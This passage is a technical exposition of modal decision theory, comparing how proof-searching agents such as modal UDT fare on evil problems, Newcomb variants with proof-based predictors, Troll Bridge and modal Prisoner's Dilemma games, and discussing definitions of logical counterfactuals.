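The program is not a modal decision theory, which is a list of formulas fixed before the world is specified. A modal decision theory can respond to what PA proves about the world, but it cannot read how the world's formulas are written or add boxes to its own tests to suit a complicated world. It makes the same choice in any two worlds whose formulas are provably equivalent, even if one contains a thousand superfluous boxes. Adding a rule for choosing n within GL therefore gives another fixed list of formulas, with its own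 evil problem. The same applies to agents that try PA, PA+1 and so on up to some fixed limit.

The program itself has no modal evil problem. Such a problem would have to contain a closed formula that correctly describes what the program does when it faces that problem. But the program can evaluate any closed formula, and if the formula describes it as taking action 1, it takes action 2. The world cannot simulate the program, just as a predictor without a halting oracle cannot simulate an agent that has one. If decision problems could be arbitrary programs, a world could call the program that chooses n. The program would then have to analyse a world that contains the program, and the earlier regress would return.

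One could also avoid choosing n by adding all the consistency axioms at once. The resulting system, PA+ω, proves or disproves every closed formula of GL, and all its axioms are true. The proof of the first theorem still works, so an agent that searches for proofs in PA+ω does best on every fair modal problem. No formula of GL can express this agent's search, since the agent would then be a modal decision theory and would lose on its evil problem.

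An evil problem for this agent has to refer to provability in PA+ω, which GL cannot express but arithmetic can. Barasz and colleagues give the consistency of PA+ω as an example of an arithmetical statement that no PA+n settles. Using such statements, one can again construct a world that rewards acting differently from the agent.

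## Two ways to ask whether an agent could have done better

The theorems about added axioms compare modal UDT with other agents facing the same problem. One can also ask whether UDT itself would have got a better outcome by acting differently. These questions can have different answers. On UDT's evil problem, some other agents do better than UDT, but it seems UDT could not have done better whatever it did.

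Fallenstein's *Third-person counterfactuals* distinguishes counterfactuals an agent uses to choose an action from those an observer uses to judge the choice. An agent uses a first-person counterfactual when it works out what would follow from an action to decide whether to take it. In modal UDT, the implications Aᵢ → Uⱼ play this role. An outside observer uses a third-party counterfactual to judge whether the agent should have acted differently, and can imagine the different action in two ways. A physical counterfactual replaces the agent with another that does take the action. A logical counterfactual keeps the same agent and supposes that it acts differently. For a deterministic agent this supposition is impossible, much like supposing that a sum has a different result.

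### Another agent in the slot

Physical counterfactuals are easy to evaluate in the modal setting. If an agent had taken action i, it would have gotten whatever the constant agent for action i gets. This requires no reasoning from a false assumption, because the constant agent does take action i. Both optimality theorems use physical counterfactuals, which Easwaran, Fallenstein and Soares chose because they seemed easier to reason about.

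A theorem of this kind can show that no agent in the same position would have done better. This is a statement about actions only if the problem is fair. For example, the earlier problem gives the best outcome exactly to agents that PA can prove take action 2. If modal UDT tries action 1 first, it takes action 1 at levels 0 and 1 and action 2 at every later level. It does worse than the constant agent for action 2, but its choice of action isn't the reason, since both take action 2.

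Evil problems are fair, so the comparison does concern actions in these problems. In UDT's evil problem, the simulated agent takes action 1. Replacing UDT with a different agent doesn't change the simulated agent, and the replacement gets the best outcome if it takes action 2, so UDT fails by this standard.

Suppose instead that UDT itself had taken action 2. The simulated agent is also UDT, so it would have taken action 2 as well. The two actions would still have matched, so UDT would still have got the second-best outcome. By this standard UDT made no mistake, and neither does any other decision theory on its own evil problem. The proof that every decision theory fails on some fair problem therefore depends on physical counterfactuals and does not carry over to logical ones.

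### GlobalUDT

Making logical counterfactuals precise requires defining what would have happened if a given agent had done something it does not do. In *A different angle on UDT*, Soares asks which action is the best one available to a given agent in a given environment, regardless of the agent's algorithm, whereas decision theory usually asks which algorithm an agent should run. Anyone who could answer Soares's question could also build a good agent by having it apply the same method to its own model of the world. Fallenstein points out that one can also go in the other direction and try to turn an agent's first-person counterfactuals into a standard for judging other agents.

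Soares's candidate, GlobalUDT, runs modal UDT's search with the agent as an additional input, so it can recommend an action to any agent. An agent that runs GlobalUDT on its world and its own source code is proof-based UDT, and the recommendation is correct for that agent.

For other agents it can be badly wrong. Soares's example is a program that always returns Low and gets 1, although Med would get 2 and High would get 3. Because of spurious proofs, GlobalUDT recommends whichever of High and Med it checks first.

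According to Soares, the method works on UDT because finding out what UDT does requires knowing that PA is consistent, which PA does not prove. This explanation does not apply to a judge with stronger axioms. Soares mentions a judge who uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, to evaluate a UDT agent that uses PA.

PA+1 is already too strong in the choice between a $5 and a $10 bill. If UDT uses PA and tries the $5 first, it takes the $5 at level 0 and the $10 at every later level. PA+1 excludes level 0, so it proves that the agent does not take the $5, and hence that taking the $5 would yield $10. A version of GlobalUDT that uses PA+1 and considers the $5 first would therefore recommend the $5 to an agent that correctly takes the $10.

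### Which copies change?

Soares is not convinced that there is a right answer for the program that always returns Low, at least without more context. A variant in the discussion under his post shows why. It can be written as a world that builds its payoff table by running three programs, h, m and l, which always return High, Med and Low respectively. The world assigns a payoff of 3 to h's output, then 2 to m's, and then 1 to l's. The agent A then gets the payoff assigned to its own output.

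A and l are the same program, and it is unclear what supposing that this program returned High would involve:

- If only A changes, it gets the 3 filed under High.
- If only l changes, nothing is filed under Low any more, and A gets no payoff.
- If both change, the 1 overwrites the 3 under High, and A gets 1.

The discussion lists these three answers and concludes that none is objectively correct. It applies the same idea to the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, where the right move depends on whether you think you "could" change one player's move without changing the other's.

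On an evil problem, too, the outcome depends on which copies of the agent change their action. Physical counterfactuals change only the real agent's action, and then it wins. Counterfactuals based on proofs also change the simulated agent's action, since PA proves that the two act alike, and then the real agent does not win.

An agent could avoid the difficulty by using physical counterfactuals for its own decisions. Benson-Tilsen remarks that if a world's payoffs depend only on behaviour, the agent could evaluate its actions correctly by looking for proofs about what other programs would get in its place. Benson-Tilsen kept to proofs about the agent itself because the aim was to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by deduction. A modal decision theory could not use proofs about other programs anyway, because it receives the world's formulas with itself already substituted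 in and cannot replace itself with another program.

### Fallenstein's repair

GlobalUDT goes wrong by trusting implications that hold only because the agent provably does not take the action. Fallenstein therefore adds a condition. Let A be an agent and U its world, with the agent already in it. Action i *leads to* outcome j if

PA proves Aᵢ → Uⱼ, and PA does not prove ¬Aᵢ.

PA proves a closed formula exactly when it is true at every level, so one can check the definition in a table. Action i leads to outcome j if the agent takes action i at some level and gets outcome j at every level where it does. Most of these levels describe things that do not happen. Fallenstein describes the same idea with models of PA, mathematical structures in which all of PA's axioms are true. In some of these models, a falsehood such as □⊥ is also true, and these serve as "impossible possible worlds" in which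 the agent takes actions it does not really take.

For each action there are three possibilities:

- The agent takes the action at some level, and always with the same outcome. The action then leads to that outcome.
- The agent takes the action at no level, so PA proves that it does not take it. The counterfactual is *missing*.
- The agent takes the action at several levels, with different outcomes. The counterfactual is *ambiguous*.

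For the program that always returns Low, the counterfactuals for High and Med are missing. Fallenstein considers this reasonable. The program's formulas are ⊥, ⊥ and ⊤, and a formula of its world might be ⊤ ∧ (⊥ ∨ ¬⊤). We can't tell from that formula which symbols stand for the agent, so we can't tell what would change if the agent acted differently.

The version of Newcomb's problem with four payoffs gives clear answers. Modal UDT takes both boxes at level 1 and gets $1,000. At every other level it takes only the sealed box and gets $1,000,000, so each action leads to the outcome one would expect. The judge can evaluate two-boxing only because UDT two-boxes at level 1, which it does because of the chicken rule implicit in its search.

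On its evil problem, UDT takes action 2 at level 1 and action 1 at every other level, and always gets the second-best outcome. Both actions therefore lead to the second-best outcome, which agrees with the informal view that acting differently would not have helped. The agent that always takes action 1 also loses on its own evil problem, and it seems just as clear that acting differently would not have helped it. But PA proves that this agent never takes action 2, so the definition provides no counterfactual for action 2 and cannot give the same verdict.

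In the consistency problem, action 1 is best if PA is consistent and action 2 is best otherwise. UDT takes action 1 at levels 0 and 2, getting the worse outcome at level 0 and the best at level 2. From level 3 on, it takes action 2 and gets the worse outcome. The counterfactual for action 1 is ambiguous, so the judge cannot determine what that action would have led to, but the ambiguity is at least a warning that UDT's choice may be bad.

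A comment under Fallenstein's post proposes to resolve such cases with stronger axioms, so that action i would lead to outcome j if, for some true closed formula φ, PA+φ proves Aᵢ → Uⱼ but not ¬Aᵢ. Fallenstein agreed and replied that it is enough to let φ be one of the consistency axioms ¬□ⁿ⊥. Some such restriction is necessary, because different choices of φ can give different answers. In the consistency problem, PA+1 excludes level 0 and proves that action 1 leads to the best outcome. But the formula □⊥ ∨ ¬□□□⊥ is also true, and it is false only at levels 1 and 2. Using it as the axiom excludes level 2 but not level 0, and action 1 then leads to the worse outcome.

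With consistency axioms alone, the answers cannot conflict. If the agent takes an action at only finitely many levels, that action leads to the outcome at the last of those levels. The action the agent settles on leads to the outcome the world settles on. No counterfactuals are ambiguous, although some can still be missing.

### When modal UDT is optimal by this standard

Fallenstein calls an agent and its world *fully informative* if every action leads to some outcome in the original sense, with proofs in PA. In such a case, the agent is optimal if no other action leads to a better outcome than the action it takes. Modal UDT with PA is optimal in every fully informative case.

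To prove this, let j be the best outcome to which any action leads, and let i be the first action in the search order that leads to it. PA proves Aᵢ → Uⱼ, so the search stops there or earlier. Suppose that it stops at some other action k, with a proof of Aₖ → Uₗ. PA does not prove ¬Aₖ, because the case is fully informative, so action k leads to outcome l. This outcome cannot be better than j, since j is the best outcome on offer. It cannot be worse, since the search would then have reached j first. So action k also leads to outcome j, and UDT takes an action that leads to the best outcome. (In fact k must be i, which is the first such action.)

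The condition excludes some cases where nothing goes wrong. Suppose UDT chooses between $5 and $10 and tries the $10 first. PA proves that it takes the $10, so the counterfactual for the $5 is missing. Fallenstein therefore calls a case *sufficiently informative* if it is fully informative or if PA proves Aᵢ → U₁ for some action i. An agent now also counts as optimal if it actually gets the best outcome, U₁.

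Modal UDT is optimal in every sufficiently informative case. If the case is fully informative, the argument above applies. Otherwise PA proves that some action implies U₁, so the search stops in its first round and UDT gets U₁.

Modal UDT can therefore lose the guarantee only because of ambiguous counterfactuals, never because of missing ones. If PA proves ¬Aᵢ, it also proves Aᵢ → U₁, which makes the case sufficiently informative.

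The extended standard makes little sense for other agents. For example, one constant agent takes only the sealed box in the four-payoff version of Newcomb's problem. PA proves that this agent does not take both boxes, so PA also proves that if it takes both, it gets $1,001,000. Because the case is sufficiently informative and the agent gets only $1,000,000, it does not count as optimal, even though no agent can get more. This cannot happen to UDT, which would act on any proof that an action brings the top outcome.

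UDT unsurprisingly passes, since the judge relies on the same implications in PA as UDT does. Passing shows that UDT has not overlooked an action that provably leads to something better. But these implications can fail to describe what would really have happened, as they do in a problem Fallenstein constructed.

### The best outcome, unless the agent provably refuses it

The problem has two actions and three outcomes. Action 2 always brings the middle outcome. Action 1 brings the best outcome, unless PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, in which case it brings the worst:

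P₁(a) = a₁ ∧ ¬□¬a₁

P₂(a) = a₂

P₃(a) = a₁ ∧ □¬a₁

(Fallenstein's published version repeats the first formula in the third line. This is a misprint, since an agent that took action 1 would then get two outcomes or none.)

The exception never applies. PA proves no falsehoods, so if an agent takes action 1, PA does not prove that the agent doesn't take it. Every agent that takes action 1 therefore gets the best outcome, but modal UDT takes action 2. The table shows the version of modal UDT that uses PA and tries action 1 first.

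| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| □(A₁ → U₁) (then action 1) | true | false | false |
| □(A₂ → U₁) (then action 2) | true | true | false |
| □(A₁ → U₂) (then action 1) | true | false | false |
| □(A₂ → U₂) (then action 2) | true | true | true |
| UDT's choice | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| □¬A₁ | true | false | false |
| Outcome | worst | middle | middle |

The formula □¬A₁ is true at a level if the agent has not taken action 1 at any lower level. An agent therefore gets the worst outcome the first time it takes action 1, and the best outcome whenever it takes action 1 at a later level. UDT takes action 1 at level 0 and gets the worst outcome. Its test of A₁ → U₁ fails at every later level, so it never takes action 1 again.

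Fallenstein proves the result with Löb's theorem instead. The main step is to show that PA proves A₁ → □¬A₁, which means that if UDT takes action 1, then PA proves that it does not. By Löb's theorem, it is enough to derive this statement in PA from the assumption that it is provable:

1. Assume that PA proves A₁ → □¬A₁. U₃ is equivalent to A₁ ∧ □¬A₁, so PA also proves A₁ → U₃.
2. Assume that UDT takes action 1. PA proves A₂ → U₂, so the search stops there at the latest. UDT can have taken action 1 only because the search stopped earlier, at a proof of A₁ → U₁ or of A₁ → U₂.
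3. PA then proves that action 1 brings two different outcomes. Only one outcome can occur, so PA proves ¬A₁.

This establishes A₁ → □¬A₁, and with it A₁ → U₃. If UDT took action 1, PA would prove the false statement ¬A₁. So UDT takes action 2.

The case is also fully informative. Action 1 leads to the worst outcome, because UDT gets that outcome at the only level where it takes action 1. Action 2 leads to the middle outcome. UDT therefore counts as optimal, even though the constant agent for action 1 gets the best outcome. Unlike in the consistency problem, there is no ambiguous counterfactual to warn the judge.

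The problem is fair but not provably extensional, so the first optimality theorem does not apply. Agents that take the same action get the same outcome, but GL does not prove this. Fallenstein suspected as much but had not checked it, and a single level is enough to confirm it. Compare the constant agent for action 1 with an agent that takes action 2 at level 0 and action 1 afterwards. At level 1 both take action 1. The constant agent gets the best outcome there because it already took action 1 at level 0, while the other agent gets the worst because it is taking action 1 for the first time.

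### Do stronger axioms help?

Fallenstein gave two incompatible answers to this question. The first was that UDT takes action 2 even with a proof system stronger than PA, and the later one was that the proof works only for PA. Levels show that the answer depends on the order in which the agent tries its actions. Each cell of the next table gives the agent's choice and the outcome if it takes action 1.

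| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA, action 1 first | 1, worst | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| PA, action 2 first | 2 | 1, worst | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| PA+1, action 1 first | 1, worst | 1, best | 1, best | 1, best | 1, best |
| PA+1, action 2 first | 2 | 2 | 1, worst | 2 | 2 |
| PA+2, action 2 first | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1, worst | 2 |

PA+1 is enough in Fallenstein's order, which puts action 1 first. The agent gets the worst outcome at level 0 but ignores that level. At level 1 it has nothing to check yet, so it takes action 1 again and gets the best outcome. Its test of action 1 then succeeds at every later level.

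When action 2 comes first, no consistency axiom helps. An agent with PA+n takes action 2 at levels 0 to n and first takes action 1 at level n+1, which it does not ignore. The outcome there is the worst one, so the agent returns to action 2 permanently.

A weaker axiom succeeds where PA+2 fails. The formula ¬□⊥ → ¬□□⊥, "if PA is consistent, so is PA+1", is false only at level 1. If UDT has this axiom and tries action 2 first, it takes action 1 for the first time at level 1, but it ignores that level because the axiom is false there. At level 2 it takes action 1 again, gets the best outcome and keeps taking it. PA+2 proves everything this agent's system proves, but an agent with PA+2 gets a worse outcome. The first optimality theorem rules this out on provably extensional problems, where further true axioms do no harm once the agent has enough of them.

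Even the order with action 1 first is safe only on this problem. Fallenstein notes that one can construct a similar problem for a stronger system. For an agent with PA+n, the new problem replaces □¬a₁ with the statement that PA+n proves ¬a₁. The agent takes action 1 at levels 0 to n and gets the worst outcome at all of them, including level n, which the agent does not ignore. It takes action 2 from level n+1 on.

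### Three problems that look the same from inside

No further repair of the definition can get all such cases right if it is based only on what PA proves about the agent and its outcome. Three problems show this. In all three, action 2 always brings the middle outcome, and UDT uses PA and tries action 1 first. In the second, action 1 pays off only if PA is consistent. This second problem is the world with payoffs of 10, 5 and 0 from *a counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals*, by Sam Eisenstat.

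| What action 1 brings | Does another agent do better than UDT? | Is UDT optimal by Fallenstein's definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Always the worst outcome | no | yes |
| The best outcome if PA is consistent, otherwise the worst | yes | yes |
| The best outcome, unless PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, otherwise the worst | yes | yes |

On all three problems, UDT takes action 1 at level 0 and gets the worst outcome, then takes action 2 at every later level and gets the middle outcome. The formulas for its actions are therefore provably equivalent across the three problems, and so are the formulas for the outcomes. Anyone who judges UDT only by these formulas, up to provable equivalence, has to give the same verdict on all three problems, even though UDT is right to take action 2 on the first and wrong to take it on the other two.

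The two ways of judging give different verdicts on evil problems. With UDT in the slot, its evil problem is provably equivalent to a world in which everybody gets the second-best outcome whatever they do. A judge who sees only the finished world therefore has no reason to blame UDT in either case. A judge who uses physical counterfactuals can tell the two problems apart by looking at each one before UDT goes into the slot.

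Eisenstat's example is in one respect a more serious objection to logical counterfactuals than Fallenstein's. His problem is provably extensional, so UDT's failure on it isn't due to a payoff that depends on what PA proves about the agent. In another respect, Fallenstein's example is more robust. UDT wins on Eisenstat's problem if it tries action 2 first, because it then doesn't take action 1 until level 1, where PA counts as consistent. On Fallenstein's problem, UDT gets the worst outcome at whichever level it first takes action 1.

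### Reasoning from an action back to its cause

Eisenstat allows that we may be uncertain what would have happened if the agent in his example had taken action 1, and might give some probability to a payoff of 10 and some to a payoff of 0. He finds it surprising that a definition of counterfactuals would make the less plausible payoff certain.

He traces the error to one step in the proof that action 1 brings 0. The proof assumes that the agent takes action 1, infers that the agent's search must have found a proof, and derives from this that PA is inconsistent. The inference from the action to the search is logically valid, but it runs from an effect back to its cause, because the search causes the action. Causal models avoid this with "graph surgery". To find out what an action would bring about, one cuts the links to its causes, sets the action by hand, and follows only its effects. Eisenstat's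 example shows that nobody yet has a good counterpart of this operation for logic.

Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* has the same structure. An agent can cross a bridge and gain 10, or stay and get 0, but if PA is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge when the agent crosses, and the agent gets −10. Reasoning in PA, suppose that the agent crosses and that PA proves that crossing brings −10. The agent is written to cross only if PA proves that crossing brings 10 or 0, so PA is inconsistent and the troll blows up the bridge. PA therefore proves that crossing brings −10 if this is provable in PA. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing brings −10, so the agent stays.

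Demski's later *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* mentions that an agent can easily cross the bridge by evaluating actions with a separate notion of counterfactual, causal or logical, instead of updating on what crossing implies. Eisenstat presented the problem as an argument for doing this, and Demski was sceptical of that argument for a long time. Anyone using this approach to judge modal agents would still have to define the separate notion.

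One attempt used the length of proofs. Scott Garrabrant had conjectured that if the shortest proof of "if φ, then ψ" is much shorter than any proof of "if φ, then not ψ", then ψ is what would really follow from φ. Eisenstat's example refutes this, because PA has a proof that action 1 brings 0 and none that it brings 10. In *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*, LaVictoire proposed an amended version specifically for third-party counterfactuals. The judge adds to the axioms that PA is consistent and that the agent takes action 1. Together these assumptions are contradictory, so every statement and its negation can be proved from them. Each statement gets a value between 0 and 1, which is high if the statement has a much shorter proof than its negation.

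On Eisenstat's problem this gives the intuitive answer. The payoff of 10 follows directly from the two assumptions and the definition of the world. A proof that the payoff is 0 is longer because it must use Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. LaVictoire expected the same reasoning to work for Fallenstein's problem. An agent that decided by these values could not be a modal agent, since GL cannot express the length of a proof.

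The values become less informative when a contradiction is easy to find. LaVictoire observes that a mathematician could reason fairly confidently about what mathematics would be like if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, because the actual proof of the theorem is so long. This kind of reasoning fails when an assumption contradicts the axioms within a few lines, because any statement and its negation then both have short proofs. LaVictoire proposed the amended conjecture with limited confidence, and according to an update to the post, Eisenstat found a counterexample to it as well.

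## When the world predicts the agent instead of running it

In Fallenstein's problem, the reward for action 1 depends on what PA can prove about the agent. A world can therefore refer to an agent in two ways. The world runs the agent and responds to its action when a₁ appears outside every box. When a₁ appears inside a box, the world instead predicts the agent by searching for a proof, and the outcome depends on whether it finds one.

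A problem that only runs the agent is always extensional, but a problem that predicts the agent may not be, because an agent may take an action that PA can't prove it takes. LaVictoire describes the problems covered by the optimality theorems as the truly one-player games, in which the agent proves things about the world but not the reverse.

### Newcomb's problem with a predictor that searches for proofs

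In Slepnev's program for Newcomb's problem, the predictor runs the agent, so its prediction is always right. Suppose that it instead fills the sealed box if and only if PA proves that the agent takes only that box. With a₁ for one-boxing and a₂ for two-boxing, the payoffs are:

- U₁, $1,001,000, with the formula a₂ ∧ □a₁;
- U₂, $1,000,000, with the formula a₁ ∧ □a₁;
- U₃, $1,000, with the formula a₂ ∧ ¬□a₁;
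- U₄, nothing, with the formula a₁ ∧ ¬□a₁.

No agent gets the first payoff, because PA proves only truths. But an agent that one-boxes now gets nothing if PA cannot prove that it will one-box. The constant one-boxing agent gets the million.

Modal UDT never gets the million from this predictor, whatever true axiom it adds to PA and whichever action it tries first. This follows from the chicken rule implicit in its search. If the agent does not get the top outcome, there is no action that PA proves the agent avoids. So PA does not prove that the agent avoids two-boxing. This means PA does not prove that the agent one-boxes, so the predictor leaves the sealed box empty.

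The table shows the version that uses PA and tries one-boxing first.

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDT's choice | one-box | two-box | two-box | one-box | default |
| Sealed box (□A₁) | full | full | empty | empty | empty |
| Payoff | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | nothing | $1,000 or nothing |

By level 4 each action has led to two different payoffs, so every test fails and the agent takes its default action. The agent gets $1,000 if that default is two-boxing and nothing otherwise. The chicken rule makes UDT take each action at some level, but this predictor pays only agents that one-box at every level.

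### Two worlds that no theory wins

The constant one-boxer shows that this failure is specific to modal UDT. LaVictoire, who worked out the example with Herreshoff, found a pair of problems that no modal decision theory can win together. Each has two actions and two outcomes:

- The first world gives the best outcome if PA proves that the agent takes action 1, so P₁(a) = □a₁.
- The second gives it if PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, so P₁(a) = □¬a₁.

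A constant agent wins each of them. For the impossibility proof, let T be any modal decision theory, and let A₁ and B₁ mean that T takes action 1 in the first and second world respectively. The variables of T occur only inside boxes. If PA is inconsistent, every boxed formula is true, so T takes the same action in both worlds. PA can prove this:

□⊥ → (A₁ ↔ B₁)

Suppose that T wins in both worlds. Then PA proves A₁ and ¬B₁, so it proves that the two choices differ. Together with the line above, this means that PA proves ¬□⊥, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. So T loses in at least one of the worlds.

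The argument is even shorter in terms of levels. Every boxed formula is true at level 0, so T cannot distinguish the two worlds there and takes the same action in both. In the world that rewards the other action, the condition for the best outcome is therefore false at every later level.

Modal UDT with PA, trying action 1 first, makes these choices:

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
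|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice in the first world | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Outcome | best | best | best | best |
| Choice in the second world | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Outcome | best | worse | worse | worse |

The second world is the earlier problem that gives the best outcome exactly to agents that PA can prove take action 2. From level 3 on, UDT takes action 2 because that action provably leads to the worse outcome. UDT gets the worse outcome because PA cannot prove that it takes action 2, although PA+2 can.

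Every theory fails at least one of these two problems, unlike an evil problem, which has to be built against a particular theory. A suitable axiom makes modal UDT best on any finite list of fair problems, but no axiom makes it best on both of these. LaVictoire was unhappy with the name "modal UDT" because this failure means the procedure does not do what intuitions about updateless decision theory require.

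### Giving the predictor stronger axioms

Although PA+2 can prove what UDT does in the second world, using a stronger predictor does not necessarily solve the problem, because the predictor is part of the world and changing it also changes the agent's choices.

In the comments on *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT*, a reader asked whether any decision theory can win in both worlds if the worlds search for proofs in PA+100. LaVictoire's proof no longer works as it stands, because PA+100 proves that PA is consistent. The reader concluded that the answer was trivially yes, since an agent can do one thing if a proof search succeeds and another if it fails. A comment generalised this to N actions, with one world for each action, where the agent wins if PA+M proves that it takes that action. It conjectures that some decision theory wins in all N worlds if and only if M is at least N−1.

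The comment only sketches an argument, and the conjecture is false for modal decision theories. The statement "PA+M proves that the agent takes action i" is true for every i at levels 0 to M, because levels below M don't affect what PA+M proves. All N worlds therefore give the best outcome at those levels. A theory's choice at any level depends only on the outcomes at lower levels, so it makes the same choices in all the worlds up to level M+1. This includes level M, which does affect what PA+M proves. PA+M can therefore prove the required action in at most one world, so no modal theory wins two of these worlds, however large M is.

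The toy theory from the beginning, which takes action 1 if PA proves that the best outcome will occur and otherwise takes action 2, is an example of the reader's proposal. In the second world with PA+100 as predictor, it takes action 1 up to level 101 and action 2 from level 102 on. PA+102 can prove that the theory settles on action 2, but the world uses PA+100 to make its prediction.

### An agent that raises its axioms as it searches

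*PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* is mainly about a different agent, *escalating modal UDT*, which searches in the same order as modal UDT but uses PA+1 for its first test, PA+2 for its second, and so on. In an ordinary UDT agent, the later tests cannot assume that the systems used in the earlier tests are consistent, so they cannot prove that those tests failed. Escalating modal UDT avoids this problem by adding one consistency axiom after each failure.

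LaVictoire had conjectured that the escalating agent does well against a predictor using PA+m, if m is larger than the number of tests and the payoff is a simple function of the agent's action and of what the predictor proves. The conjecture had two parts. The predictor would always be able to prove which action the agent takes, and the agent would choose the best action given a correct prediction. The post refutes each part with a world in which the agent has two actions, α and β, and the predictor uses PA+100:

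| | Payoff for α if PA+100 proves that the agent takes β | Payoff for α otherwise | Payoff for β |
|---|---|---|---|
| First environment | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Second environment | 0 | 10 | 5 |

In the first environment, an agent that tries α before β first looks for a proof that α yields 10. If it found one, it would take α and get 10. But α yields 10 only if PA+100 proves that the agent takes β, so PA+100 would have proved a false statement. The test therefore fails. The tests for "β yields 10" and "α yields 5" also fail. The test for "β yields 5" succeeds, so the agent takes β.

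The predictor cannot prove that the agent takes β, because PA+100 cannot prove its own consistency. If PA+100 were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that the agent takes β, so α would yield 10. The agent would find a proof that α yields 10 and take α. In terms of levels, the agent takes α from level 0 to level 101 and β from level 102 on, so the predictor again needs two more axioms for the proof.

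The agent still gets as much as any agent can in the first environment, since a payoff of 10 would require PA+100 to prove a falsehood. The second environment is Fallenstein's problem about the provably refused action, with PA+100 in place of PA. An agent that always takes α gets 10, because PA+100 has no proof that it takes β. To do the same, the escalating agent would have to prove that α yields 10. The post shows that this amounts to proving the consistency of PA+100, which the weak system used in the first test cannot do, so the agent takes β and gets 5.

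The prediction is correct this time. The agent takes α at levels 0, 1 and 3, and β at level 2 and from level 4 on, so PA+4 already proves that it settles on β. An agent can therefore be predictable and still do worse than a constant one.

The post suggests building a predictor that always succeeds by adding to PA every true statement of the form "all numbers pass this mechanical check". "No number codes a proof of ψ" has this form, so the predictor could prove the outcome of every proof search, whether it succeeds or fails. However, no program could list the predictor's axioms.

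### The agent that simulates its predictor

So far, neither the agent nor the predictor could follow the other's reasoning to the end, because both searched for proofs without a limit. *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* sets up two versions of Newcomb's problem, one that limits the predictor's search and one that limits the agent's. In each, the side with the limit gets the stronger axioms of ZFC, which prove that PA proves only truths.

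In the first version, the predictor searches all proofs in PA, and the agent searches ZFC proofs of length up to some large N. ZFC proves, without writing out every step, that PA can trace the agent's bounded search to its end. ZFC therefore has a short proof, of length roughly log N, that the agent one-boxes if and only if PA proves that it does.

ZFC rules out a payoff of $1,001,000, so if ZFC is consistent, the hidden chicken rule ensures that the agent finds no proof that any action yields this payoff. The agent finds a proof that one-boxing yields $1,000,000, so it one-boxes. PA proves that it does, so the sealed box is full. Modal UDT fails against the same kind of predictor because PA cannot prove the outcome of a search that never ends.

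A commenter thought the post underestimates the length of the trace, since each step has to record the machine's whole memory. This doesn't matter here, because the predictor has no limit and the agent never has to write the trace down.

The second version swaps the two searches, so the predictor searches ZFC proofs of length up to N, and the agent searches all proofs in PA. The agent can now work out what the predictor does. If the sealed box is full, PA proves that two-boxing brings $1,001,000. If it is empty, PA proves that two-boxing brings $1,000, and no better payoff is provable. The agent two-boxes in both cases. ZFC has a short proof of this, so the predictor finds it and leaves the box empty. The agent gets $1,000, although a simple program that always one-boxes would get $1,000,000.

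This problem is known as "agent simulates predictor", and in it additional computing power appears to hurt the agent. The agent receives no observation, but it treats the result of its own calculation as an updating agent treats an observation. It takes the contents of the box as given and overlooks that they depend on its choice. Slepnev had described a similar problem in 2011, and the post credits him with a formal model of it.

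One commenter points out that PA, the agent's system, does not prove that ZFC, the predictor's system, is consistent. If ZFC were inconsistent, its proofs would not be a reliable guide to the agent's choice, so one could argue that two-boxing is right. The commenter still finds the result worrying, because PA proves that one-boxing brings nothing but does not prove that it brings a million. One might expect a supposition about an action never taken to support both conclusions or neither.

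A game by Slepnev shows the same disadvantage without using formal logic. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Soares and Fallenstein's account of it. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. A human who knows only that UDT is a powerful predictor writes 9, expecting UDT to foresee this, and UDT does so and writes 1.

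### Games between programs that search for proofs

When two programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma with access to each other's source code, each is part of the other's world and may predict the other's action. FairBot, for example, looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates. If a₁ is cooperation and a₂ is defection, the four payoffs against FairBot have the same formulas as in Newcomb's problem with a proof-searching predictor. Modal UDT therefore never gets FairBot to cooperate.

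A theorem by Barasz and colleagues shows that this is part of a wider trade-off. A modal program that bases its choice only on what PA proves about the opponent's move against it can achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot only if it also cooperates with CooperateBot. CooperateBot always cooperates, so the best reply to it is to defect.

FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that the program cooperates. In that case PA also proves that FairBot cooperates, so FairBot's move is provably equivalent to CooperateBot's. A program that depends only on its opponent's move must therefore act the same way against both.

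The same reasoning applies to decision theories in Newcomb's problem. Any modal decision theory that gets the million from the proof-searching predictor also one-boxes in a second problem, where the sealed box is full whatever the agent does, and so misses the extra $1,000 it would get by two-boxing. This is another pair of problems on which no modal theory is best, and the second problem is fair.

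Programs in a game can avoid this trade-off by checking how their opponents act toward third parties. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, and no opponent can defect against it while it cooperates.

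A modal decision theory cannot address such questions because it receives only the finished world, while a program in these games receives its opponent's code. *On notation for modal udt* points out that a decision theory that received the problem with the agent's slot still open could copy the best constant agent. That would be optimal on every extensional problem, but it would sidestep the original question of how an agent should decide when it is an ordinary part of the world, with no marked slot for a replacement.

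Opponents can ask about third parties too, and this rules out a best program for the game. Arbital's *Modal combat* gives the example of TrollBot, which cooperates with a program x exactly if PA proves that x cooperates with DefectBot:

TrollBot(x) ↔ □x(DefectBot)

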